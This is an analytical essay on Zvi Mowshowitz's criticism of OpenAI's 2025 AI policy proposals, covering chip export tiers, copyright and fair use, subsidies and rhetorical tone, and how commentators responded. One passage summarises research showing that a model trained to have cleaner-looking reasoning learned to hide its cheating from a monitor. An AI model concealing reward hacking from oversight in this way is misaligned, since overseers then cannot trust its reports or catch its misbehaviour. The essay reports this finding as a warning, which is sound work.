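The proposed model ban was part of Lehane's plan to rewrite the diffusion rule. Under the Biden version, 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explained, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo faced an effective ban. All other countries had limits on how many chips they could import, which could rise if they met security standards or reached an agreement with Washington, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that even Poland and Israel were in this group.

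Lehane wanted to reverse the default, so that a country like Poland could move up to the top tier and only those with a record of leaks would stay in the middle one. His three-tier proposal had no tier for a country with a clean record that declined to commit to "democratic AI". He also did not say how Washington would judge whether a government's use of AI was democratic.

Mowshowitz summarised the plan as restricting only countries that leak technology to China or "won't play ball with OpenAI's anticompetitive proposals". His summary is blunt but fairly accurate, since the ban on Chinese equipment and models would have been among the conditions for trusted data centres. OpenAI was open about its commercial interest. Lehane described the world outside China and its allies as a "Total Addressable Market". In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he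 compared the opportunity to 1944, when America built the world's financial system on the dollar.

The tiers never came into force in either form. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The law firm O'Melveny expected negotiations with individual countries to replace the rule.

### Would losing fair use end the race?

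Lehane's most dramatic claim was about copyright. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies lose fair use.

Mowshowitz thought it was defensible to call training fair use, and in January he had written that training on public data was probably already lawful. But he called the prediction "patently absurd" because "everything is power laws". He meant that a model improves more and more slowly as its developer adds data, so losing some of the data would only partly reduce its performance.

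Lehane's letter supports this reasoning. On its second page he says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or I = k log R, where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. If a company keeps only a fraction f of its resources, intelligence falls by k log(1/f), whatever the company's original size. Losing half its resources lowers intelligence by about 30 per cent of what a tenfold increase would add. Losing nine-tenths lowers it by as much as a tenfold increase would add, which is a serious setback, but a rich company could try to make up for it with more computing power.

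The formula treats data and computing power as interchangeable, but they are only partly so. Copyright also covers almost everything people write, including blog posts and forum comments, so a strict ban on unlicensed training could remove far more than the "some percentage" Mowshowitz had in mind. Cutting resources to a hundredth would erase the gain from two tenfold increases. Books and journalism may also be worth more per word than other text.

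But companies could still pay for the data after a ruling against fair use. Some would lose time in negotiations, and small ones might not be able to afford the price, but the race would be far from over. Mowshowitz also had doubts because he did not expect the labs to obey such restrictions. That may be realistic, but it would not reassure the people whose work they use.

Mowshowitz favoured compulsory licensing, as with music on the radio, in which the law lets anyone use a work for a set fee and the owner cannot refuse. This would address Lehane's main fear, since American companies would keep their access to the data, although Chinese rivals might still pay nothing. The hard part would be setting the fee and dividing it among millions of authors, and Mowshowitz did not say how to do that.

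Others disputed Lehane's legal claim that training creates something new without eroding the commercial value of the originals. The AI researcher Alexander Doria, whom Mowshowitz quoted, replied that OpenAI's newest products compete directly with writers, journalists and Wikipedia's editors. Courts had allowed Google to scan books partly because its search tool did not replace them, and Doria thought this was "no longer really the case" for OpenAI. Doria also pointed out that models trained only on open data already exist. Their existence does not show that such training can produce a frontier model. The Hollywood signatories objected that OpenAI and Google wanted a special exemption to exploit creative work for free when they had ample money to pay for it.

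American courts have ruled for both sides. In February 2025, Thomson Reuters defeated Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used its material to build a rival legal research tool. That June, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Another judge ruled for Meta the same month because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Doria had made much the same point. These trial-court decisions do not bind other judges.

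## Why did he condemn documents whose proposals he largely accepted?

Mowshowitz condemned the two documents mainly for how OpenAI wrote them. He thought the company was being deliberately and openly cynical, and he treated that as evidence of how it would behave. This inference is fair for OpenAI's lobbyists but weaker for the company as a whole. Four months after his March post, he declined to judge the White House in the same way.

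### What he accepted

In January, Mowshowitz agreed with most of the Blueprint's security proposals, including threat briefings and secure facilities for testing models. He also supported OpenAI's suggestion that companies form a consortium on working with national security agencies. He added that antitrust law should also let them coordinate on slowing down or pausing for safety, which OpenAI had not mentioned.

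Mowshowitz thought he and OpenAI mostly wanted the same things on infrastructure. He welcomed new energy technology, although he assumed Altman wanted some of the money for Helion, a fusion company Altman has backed. He would rather have sped up permits everywhere than only in special economic zones, but he didn't expect that to happen and accepted the zones as a stupid second best.

In March, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that a power line can take ten years or more to complete, and proposed a National Transmission Highway Act. Mowshowitz thought a law on that scale should be overkill, but he considered the existing rules so bad that he would support the act if it dealt only with approvals.

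He approved of digitising government records in both critiques, but with different caveats. In January he warned that many of them shouldn't go online or into AI models. In March he noted that American companies would gain no advantage over Chinese ones if everybody could read the records.

Some of these judgements were quick and later shifted. In January, Mowshowitz worried that the compact among allied countries amounted to a request for handouts. Two months later, though OpenAI had barely changed the wording, he called it vague but a step in the right direction.

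### What he called handouts

His main economic complaint was about tax incentives and "credit enhancements", government support that lowers a project's borrowing costs. He argued that private companies would gladly build data centres once the government removed the obstacles. He made an exception for chip factories, which he thought America would have to pay for.

OpenAI argued in the Blueprint that private markets might not pay for enough infrastructure, and in its March submission that newcomers struggle to raise capital against the established cloud companies. Stargate, which came between the two documents, supports Mowshowitz's view, at least for a company as prominent as OpenAI. A small start-up might have a stronger case for government help.

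He also opposed much of the spending on research and education. OpenAI wanted the US government to fund a National AI Research Resource, which would give scientists computing power and data. Mowshowitz asked why scientists couldn't buy AI the way everyone else does, and suspected that the aim was to send business to OpenAI. He dismissed AI literacy programmes and retraining schemes, saying they never work, but cited no evidence. He did not mind letting families use 529 plans, which are tax-favoured education savings accounts, to pay for training as electricians or AI researchers.

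None of this spending alarmed him much, provided it stayed small.

### Who would pay for the university labs?

Mowshowitz misread at least one proposal in a way that hurt OpenAI. In January he quoted the opening words of an item about creating AI research labs aligned with local industries, and called it pork-barrel spending and "an attempt to pick our pockets". He left out the rest of the sentence, which proposed creating the labs by "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", so the companies would pay rather than the taxpayer.

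OpenAI repeated the clause almost word for word in March. This time Mowshowitz read it as a tax on AI companies and objected that it made no economic sense. The second reading is much closer to the text, but he did not mention the change. His earlier mistake matters because he ended the January post by saying that OpenAI wanted the public's money, and the clause was the clearest case of OpenAI offering to give something up.

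He made the opposite mistake with "federal backstops". He said he was confused about what OpenAI meant by the term beyond power plants, transmission lines and batteries. OpenAI had explained under the same heading that the government would promise in advance to buy what a project produced and would support its credit. His complaint about handouts would have been stronger if he had noticed this.

His reading of the child-safety section is harder to judge. OpenAI said that AI companies should "take steps" to stop people who build on their models from generating child sexual abuse material. Mowshowitz said this was in effect a call to ban open-source image models, because nobody knows how to release such a model and prevent that use. He would be right if a legislature turned the clause into a strict duty, since no company could guarantee the result. But OpenAI addressed the clause to companies,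 not the government, and a company can take steps, such as filtering its training data, without guaranteeing success. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, OpenAI asks for export policies that preserve "a vibrant and innovative open-source community". The best support for his reading is that, in the same list, OpenAI also tells companies to encourage "policy solutions" without saying which ones.

### Fnords and vice signaling

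Mowshowitz wrote that the Blueprint filled him with rage and made him physically ill, a reaction he said he very rarely has to documents. He blamed its "Fnords". The word comes from the *Illuminatus!* novels by Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson, in which schools train children to feel uneasy at the word "fnord" without consciously noticing it. Seeing the Fnords means noticing the manipulation. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI wanted people to see them, so that everyone would know how cynical it was being.

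One reader of the January post asked for an example of the "something much worse" that Mowshowitz said he was detecting, but nobody in the discussion supplied one. The reader, who was not a native English speaker, had found the Blueprint's first few pages a little grandstanding and too fond of the word "America", but had assumed this was how one talks to politicians. The post itself calls some passages disingenuous, including Lehane's story about the British flag bearers, the phrase "AI's Main Street", and the warning that $175 billion would go to China. These passages are openly exaggerated salesmanship, and it is difficult to see anything much worse in them.

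He also judged other readers by his own reaction, writing that if the Blueprint caused them no pain, then on some level he shouldn't trust them. This makes his claim very hard to check, because he treats disagreement as a reason to distrust the reader.

In March he relied on a clearer idea, vice signaling, which means displaying cynicism or a lack of scruple to impress an audience that likes those qualities. His main example was OpenAI's claim that the AI race would be over without fair use. He argued that OpenAI knew better than anyone how absurd this was, and that a company would publish it only if it wanted to look shameless. He could see why OpenAI might think this wise, since it would appeal to the new government and to investors. He still ended the March post as he had the January one, by saying that when people tell you who they are, you should believe them.

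Even if the letter is absurd, it is doubtful that it was meant to look shameless. Lobbyists exaggerate to get what they want, and Lehane may not have cared how the letter looked to people like Mowshowitz. But that indifference would also reveal something about OpenAI, so Mowshowitz's conclusion can hold even if the letter wasn't a deliberate signal.

A bigger difficulty is that Mowshowitz's criticism did not apply to all of OpenAI. In the same post, he praised the company's technical documents as thoughtful and transparent, naming its model spec (a description of how its models should behave), its statement on alignment, and a recent paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. As the Center for AI Safety explained, OpenAI's researchers had found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating by reading its reasoning, but that training the stronger model to have cleaner-looking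 reasoning often taught it to hide the cheating. They warned developers against such training, even though it can improve performance at first. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI's decisions about releasing models had mostly been fine. He objected to the lobbying and public relations departments and to Altman's public statements, so the January post's closing line, "OpenAI are telling us who they are", is broader than his own evidence.

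### The replies

A commenter on the January post told Mowshowitz that the Blueprint was not written for people like him. The commenter argued that the campaign to pause AI had failed with both policymakers and the public because AI safety people neither speak nor understand the language of these discussions. In the commenter's view, they should look at the proposals and discount how the wording made them feel, since a document they liked would not have persuaded its intended readers.

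John Pressman, who had already defended the March letter as a reply to the question the White House asked, expanded on this the following week. He disliked the framing, but he thought the whole Trump administration operated by vice signaling, so petitioners had to do some of it too. He found the letter's advice to aim export controls at China, stop alienating allies, and build more data centres broadly correct. He gave the letter about three out of five, having expected zero or one. He agreed with Mowshowitz that it lacked any plan for catastrophic misuse or for a superintelligent system out of control. He also wondered whether Lehane's letter matched what most OpenAI staff believed.

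Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, made a similar defence, which the journalist Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* (2025). Roon said the company had to do the hard work of finding out what the White House would be receptive to, and pointed out that the letter does mention CBRN risks.

Hashim called the tone "utterly shameless" and thought the letter read as if "a Democrat cosplaying as a Republican" had written it. His most serious charge was that it would mislead its readers, because nobody could learn from it how disruptive and dangerous OpenAI's leaders expected the technology to be. He recalled that Altman had once warned of "lights out for everybody", whereas Lehane now told Axios that the biggest risk might be missing out. Hashim also complained that Lehane's five-page introduction never mentions AI risks. This is slightly too strong, since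 Lehane warns there about DeepSeek's models and about governments that use AI to control their citizens, though he lists no danger from OpenAI's own products.

Two former OpenAI employees also criticized the letter. Gretchen Krueger noted that the company had reworded its mission statement in it, and said it didn't strike her as "particularly charitable or beneficial to all of humanity". Richard Ngo doubted that the policy team had a rival set of views. He thought people who choose public relations work tend to seek influence without trying to hold consistent beliefs, especially on subjects that sound like science fiction.

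The Center for AI Safety thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all written political documents tailored to their audience, and that nobody should read them as full or accurate accounts of the companies' beliefs. But it added that OpenAI's letter might be closer to the company's private lobbying than its earlier public statements were. If so, the letter was more candid than those statements, and Mowshowitz was right to believe it.

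Mowshowitz had two answers to the claim that OpenAI was only playing to its audience. First, he argued that a company that signals vice for strategic reasons still signals vice, and that doing so changes the company. He did not say how, but such letters might attract some recruits and put off others. Second, he said that even if OpenAI had to do some of this signalling, it did not have to do so much.

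Mowshowitz applied the same rule against deception to himself. Pressman had suggested that someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't be a neutral observer and would have every reason to lie. Mowshowitz replied that people willing to deceive for the cause would not think clearly enough to know what to aim for. He also expected deception to backfire because the same people deal with one another repeatedly.

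### What Google and Anthropic wrote to the same reader

How much we can infer from the March letter's tone depends on how a more scrupulous company would have written to the same White House. Suppose nine in ten cynical companies would send such a letter. If six in ten scrupulous companies would too, reading it should raise the odds that OpenAI is cynical by only half. If just one in ten scrupulous companies would, the odds should rise ninefold.

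The other submissions give a rough idea of which case is closer. Anthropic (2025) began its letter by supporting the effort to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership" in AI. Even the company Mowshowitz liked best borrowed the administration's vocabulary, so that much flattery reveals very little. But Anthropic also accepted that testing might have to be mandatory, and told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Mowshowitz called its suggestions a "least you can do" agenda. He complained that the letter said too little about existential risk, but later described Anthropic as staying quiet for strategic reasons. His rule evidently permits such silence, although silence about extinction can also mislead an official.

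Mowshowitz's milder reaction to Google's submission is harder to explain. Google made much the same requests as OpenAI on preemption and copyright. It also said that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", a more sweeping request on liability than the vague protections Lehane wanted for companies that joined his scheme. Google opened by complaining that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk. Yet Mowshowitz called its submission mostly ordinary corporate lobbying and was only modestly disappointed.

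Part of the gap came from substance. Google wanted government and industry to develop security standards for the most capable models, and it left open the possibility of paying copyright holders. Hashim thought OpenAI's content was weaker than Google's. But much of the gap came from tone, since Mowshowitz found Google's tone unappealing but not toxic. He had a point that OpenAI went further than the task required, because two other companies addressed the same officials without announcing that the race would be over if they lost on copyright. This defence also fits the Blueprint less well than the March letter, because OpenAI published the Blueprint before the White House had asked anyone for advice on AI dominance, although it knew who was about to take office.

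### Why did he forgive the White House its tone?

When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Mowshowitz tried to ignore any rhetoric that did not directly affect its contents. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he called the proposals "the part that matters". He had said almost the opposite about the Blueprint in January, when he wrote that he would remember its rhetoric and presentation, and OpenAI's broader goals, more than the details.

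The White House wrote at least as aggressively as OpenAI. It opened the plan by describing a race for global dominance, promised that victory would bring a golden age, and never mentioned artificial general intelligence or loss of control. Mowshowitz noticed this, and wrote in his conclusion that the rhetoric "inflicts pain upon the reader throughout". But he was very happy with the substance, which included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, federal testing of frontier models for security risks, and tighter enforcement of chip controls.

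He also read individual items in the plan more generously. In January the National AI Research Resource had looked to him like business for OpenAI, but he now called it and several other proposals "purely good". He still thought retraining was unlikely to work, but said it was cheap to try. He noted that the plan's attack on "unduly restrictive" state laws could become extreme, but allowed that it might be aimed only at a few bad ones. He had assumed the worst about OpenAI's equally vague phrase on liability protections. In January he had even said he would be all for one proposal, on standards, "in a different document".

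The best defence of this double standard is that OpenAI was asking for a voluntary scheme, so the public would have had to rely on the company's good faith, and it was fair to question its character. A government plan directs agencies to do particular things, which readers can judge directly. OpenAI's new tone was also a surprise because the company had a public-spirited mission and a record of warning about AI, while nobody expected restraint from the Trump White House. Hashim reacted similarly to Mowshowitz, writing in Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that expectations had been "rock bottom" and that the plan turned out to be fine. A research programme also deserves more suspicion when the company proposing it might profit from it.

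Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued against Mowshowitz in the comments on *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Habryka called the plan close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen, and argued that "the rhetoric is the central substance". Habryka thought most of the provisions were vague and had little force of their own, so officials would interpret them in the spirit of the opening paragraphs and could drop whatever conflicted with that spirit and add whatever suited it. On this view, tone matters more in a government's plan than in a company's letter, because thousands of officials take direction from the plan.

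Mowshowitz replied that it was hard to imagine a better report, given who had to approve it. He had refused to accept a similar excuse from OpenAI, even though Lehane was writing for the same administration as the plan's drafters. After talking with Habryka, he conceded that he should have put more emphasis on how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall course. Another commenter urged him not to bother, arguing that countless people already criticise Trump's language but few can analyse a plan's instructions to agencies.

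He could reasonably find OpenAI's tone the more surprising of the two, and care more about the character of a company that wanted to remain free of binding rules. That justifies giving its tone somewhat more weight, but not making tone the main lesson of one document and trying to ignore it in the other, especially when the other came from people with the power to carry out what they wrote.
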